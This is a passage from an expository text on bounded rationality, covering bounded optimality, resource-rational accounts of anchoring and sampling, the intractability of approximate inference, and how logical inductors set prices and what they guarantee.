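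The search then falls to a designer, who can do it once and reuse the result. It can also be much easier when the programs have a simple structure. Russell and Subramanian prove that in at least one optimal sequence of networks, each network is more accurate than the one before. With 40 networks, there are about a trillion such sequences, but a method that builds the best one step by step, reusing its earlier results, takes on the order of 1.3 million operations. This works because someone has already reduced the problem to arranging a short list of rules.

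Rules can also be learned. Russell and Subramanian prove that if every learned rule is within ε of the best possible for its running time, and every estimate of a rule's quality is within δ of the truth, then the resulting program is within ε + 2δ of optimal. For example, if ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. The δ is doubled because any agent that chooses by estimated values can overestimate its choice by δ and underestimate the best option by δ. The theorem requires training data from the environments the agent will face, so the bound is no longer guaranteed if those environments change.

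Another reply is to settle for a program that would match the best one if it ran on a machine a fixed number of times faster. Consider a program that runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer. For a deadline of t seconds, the first stage designed for at least t seconds takes less than 2t seconds, and all the stages up to and including it take less than 4t seconds in total. So on a machine four times as fast, this program does at least as well at every deadline as any program designed for that deadline does on the original machine.

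A slowdown by a factor of four is tiny compared with AIXItl's. But AIXItl searches for its programs, whereas this construction must be given the best program for each deadline. It handles uncertainty about time, but the designer still has to find the programs.

### Resource rationality

Psychologists have used the same idea to explain human thinking. *Resource rationality*, a programme associated with Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, treats the mind as making the best use of limited time and computing power. In a related account by the philosopher Thomas Icard, people reason by sampling, that is, by considering a few possibilities drawn at random according to their probabilities.

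Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that very few samples are often enough. Suppose someone must choose between two answers and takes whichever comes up more often in the samples. If the probability of the first answer is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the results are:

| Samples | Chance of choosing correctly | Points per minute if acting takes 2 seconds | Points per minute if acting takes 20 seconds |
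|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 6.7 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 4.8 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 3.7 | 1.03 |
| Unlimited | 75.0% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns assume that each sample takes a second, and that a correct choice gains a point and a wrong one loses a point. One sample is best when acting is quick, because it leaves time for more decisions, but three are better when acting is slow. Even a perfect reasoner would score no points if its samples also took time and it kept sampling forever.

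Lieder and Griffiths apply this reasoning to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman saw this as a bias. Lieder and Griffiths point out that if people start from a number and adjust it in small steps, each step takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before. Stopping early can then be the best policy, even though it leaves the estimate too close to the starting point.

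Such explanations can be too easy to find, because almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of penalties. The same problem arises when every computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues addressed it in experiments published in 2018 by varying the penalties for time and errors. As they had predicted, people adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher. This is good evidence that anchoring responds to such penalties, though a crude rule of trying harder when more is at stake would produce the same pattern. Thorstad adds that saving computation isn't the only reason to use simple rules. A complex rule can fit accidental features of past data and so predict worse than a simple one, even when computation is unlimited.

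### When approximation is no easier

Some psychologists accept that exact Bayesian reasoning is too slow for a human brain and suggest that people approximate it. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij replied in 2011 that approximation is often intractable too, meaning that the time it takes can grow very rapidly with the size of the problem. They considered several meanings of "approximate" for tasks such as finding the most probable explanation of some evidence.

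A small example shows how this can happen. It uses a logical formula about n yes-or-no facts. Someone tosses n coins, one to decide each fact, plus another coin, X, and ten spare coins. A bell rings either if X lands heads and the facts make the formula true, or if X lands tails and all n coins and all ten spare coins land heads. If the bell rings, what is the probability that X landed heads?

If no combination of facts makes the formula true, the answer is 0. If at least one does, the first case is at least 1,024 times as likely as the second, so the answer is at least 0.999. An estimate within 0.4 of the answer is therefore enough to tell whether the formula can be true. This means that a fast, general method for giving even rough answers to questions like the one about the bell could also be used to determine quickly whether any given formula can be true. Nobody knows a method that does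 this quickly for every formula, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Sampling doesn't help, because the bell almost never rings. If there are 100 facts and only one combination satisfies the formula, someone simulating the coins would need about 2¹⁰¹ attempts on average to hear it once.

Kwisthout and colleagues concluded that a theory of bounded reasoning has to restrict the problems it covers. For example, exact inference is fast if each variable has few possible values and the connections between variables nearly form a tree. Context-tree weighting is also fast because it covers only a restricted class of sources. A designer can therefore keep the ideal's rule of inference, rather than approximate it, and look for a class of problems on which a bounded agent can follow it.

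The results concern the worst case, so a method that fails on some formulas may do well on the problems people face in practice. But defending a method this way requires saying what those problems have in common, which amounts to stating a restriction.

### Credences that no fast trader can exploit

An ideal can also be restated so that a program can meet it exactly. No program can be fully coherent, and a fully coherent reasoner could have no doubts about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, such a reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) looked for a standard that allows doubts about mathematics but rules out unreasonable ones.

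Garrabrant and colleagues start from the Dutch book argument that credences are irrational if they expose a person to a sure loss. A bookmaker can exploit anyone who is unaware of some logical fact, so only a reasoner who knows every logical truth is safe from every bookmaker. Instead of requiring that knowledge, they limit the bookmakers that the reasoner must be safe from.

One can model a reasoner's credence in each sentence of a formal language as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day, a slow process of deduction produces more theorems. By day n, for example, it might have produced every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Traders buy and sell shares based on the prices. Each trader must compute its strategy for day n in *polynomial time*, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

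A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader is never more than $4.50 down and gains 50 cents every day from then on. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If it is a theorem that at least one of A and B is true, someone who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10. To avoid exploitation, the market must learn how sentences are related, not just which ones are theorems.

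### How a program sets the prices

In the first of three steps to construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues give every trader a budget and scale back any trade that could exceed it. In the second, they combine all the traders into one firm, in which trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^−(k + b). Only the first n traders take part on day n, so the calculation stays finite.

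Third, the program chooses each day's prices so that the firm's trades at those prices can't earn more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. We can show that such prices exist by using a rule that raises the price of everything the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of everything it wants to sell. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The program tries one list of prices after another until it finds one close enough to keep the firm's earnings within the 2⁻ⁿ limit.

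The firm's total gains therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If some trader could exploit the market, its fixed share of the firm would gain without limit, while the other traders together could lose the firm at most $2. The firm would then gain without limit too, which contradicts the $1 bound. So no trader on the list exploits the market, and the list includes every polynomial-time trader. As in the regret bound for mixtures, it is enough to give each competitor a fixed positive weight.

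Brouwer's theorem requires trades to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price changes a trade only slightly. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader could buy it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. With continuous trades, a trader that switches from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and that price is stable.

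This also explains why Putnam's diagonal argument doesn't rule out a logical inductor. Because the market is computable, there is a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, that it can't predict. Its prices for them tend to 50 cents, and its log loss is about one bit per sentence, as Putnam's argument requires. But the prices are so close to 50 cents that no trader on the list can react sharply enough to profit. The restated ideal therefore doesn't require a computable predictor to predict its own diagonal sequence, which is impossible.

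### What logical induction guarantees, and when

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges. The limiting prices are coherent, and they dominate Solomonoff's prior when the sentences describe a string of data, but they are only limit computable.

The more distinctive guarantees are about how early prices become accurate. If a fast program writes out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, even if the proofs get rapidly longer. For example, if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the market's probability that the output on input n is one of these gets close to 1 long before anyone could finish the run. If the digits of π look random to every fast method, the market's probability on day n that the nth digit is a 7 tends to 10%.

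The market's probabilities can even improve on questions about halting. Suppose that none of the programs in a sequence ever halts, and that a computable function sets a step limit for each one. The probability the market assigns to the nth program halting within the nth limit tends to zero, even if nobody can prove that these programs run forever. The market still never becomes certain that a program runs forever if this can't be proved.

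None of this tells us what to expect on a particular day. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches. One would look for a proof, and the other would try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a price that was still outside the margin after the computed day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an unprovable sentence's price always stays some distance below $1 in the limit, so one of the searches would succeed. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory that includes enough arithmetic, so no program can compute the day, and we again lack a stopping rule.

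The criterion also places no constraint on any finite period, so we could set every price to zero for the first trillion days of a logical inductor and it would still be a logical inductor. The method of trying out lists of prices is extremely slow, and it doesn't direct effort towards the questions an agent needs answered. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use, but they hope it will suggest practical methods, as Solomonoff's theory did with weighted mixtures of predictors. One idea it suggests is that a trader can improve the market without knowing what any sentence means, for instance by trading when a sentence and its double negation have different prices.

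Recent work suggests that it is hard to avoid settling for coherence only in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies systems that assign fixed probabilities to sentences in a language that includes arithmetic. Several natural proposals produce probabilities that lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. The most natural weakening brings them inside it, but they are still uncomputable. A logical inductor can compute its prices each day because it is allowed to revise them, but it does not become coherent until the limit.

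It also gives up the requirement, which some logicians wanted, that a reasoner become certain of a true generalisation as it sees more and more instances. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can meet this requirement and also be coherent in the limit.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. It raises the need for such probabilities when discussing programs that read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. A limited search for a proof either finds one or doesn't, but a program that assigned probabilities could also respond to strong evidence short of proof.

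### What each approach takes from the ideal

| Approach | What it takes from the unbounded ideal | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Advice model | A ranking of the agent's options | The ideal agent's own behaviour |
| Bounded optimality | The objective, expected utility | The choice of the best action at every moment |
| Resource rationality | The objective, minus the cost of thinking | Exact calculation |
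| Logical induction | The ban on exploitable credences | Protection from slow or discontinuous traders, and coherence before the limit |
| Hughes's rule | Nothing | The beliefs that only an ideal mind could reliably form |

Hughes's rule applies to both ideal and limited minds, so the ideal mind is only a special case. The advice model depends most on the ideal, because someone has to work out what the ideal adviser would say. This model resembles Carr's account, in which a single ranking supports different "oughts" as we hold more of the agent's limits fixed.

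Thorstad distinguishes ideals that describe a perfect state, such as the certain and evident knowledge that Descartes sought, from ideals that are standards for judging particular beliefs or ways of thinking, such as accuracy. Bounded optimality needs only a standard, so it is much less vulnerable to uncomputability, provided that someone can estimate the scores. The designer of a mail sorter can run two programs on the same thousand letters and count the errors, without knowing how a perfect sorter would work. But if the standard is expected reward under Solomonoff's prior, the designer can't run such a trial, because drawing a fair sample of environments from that prior would require waiting for programs that may never produce any output. MC-AIXI-CTW got its good results on mazes and card games, where the reward is easy to count.
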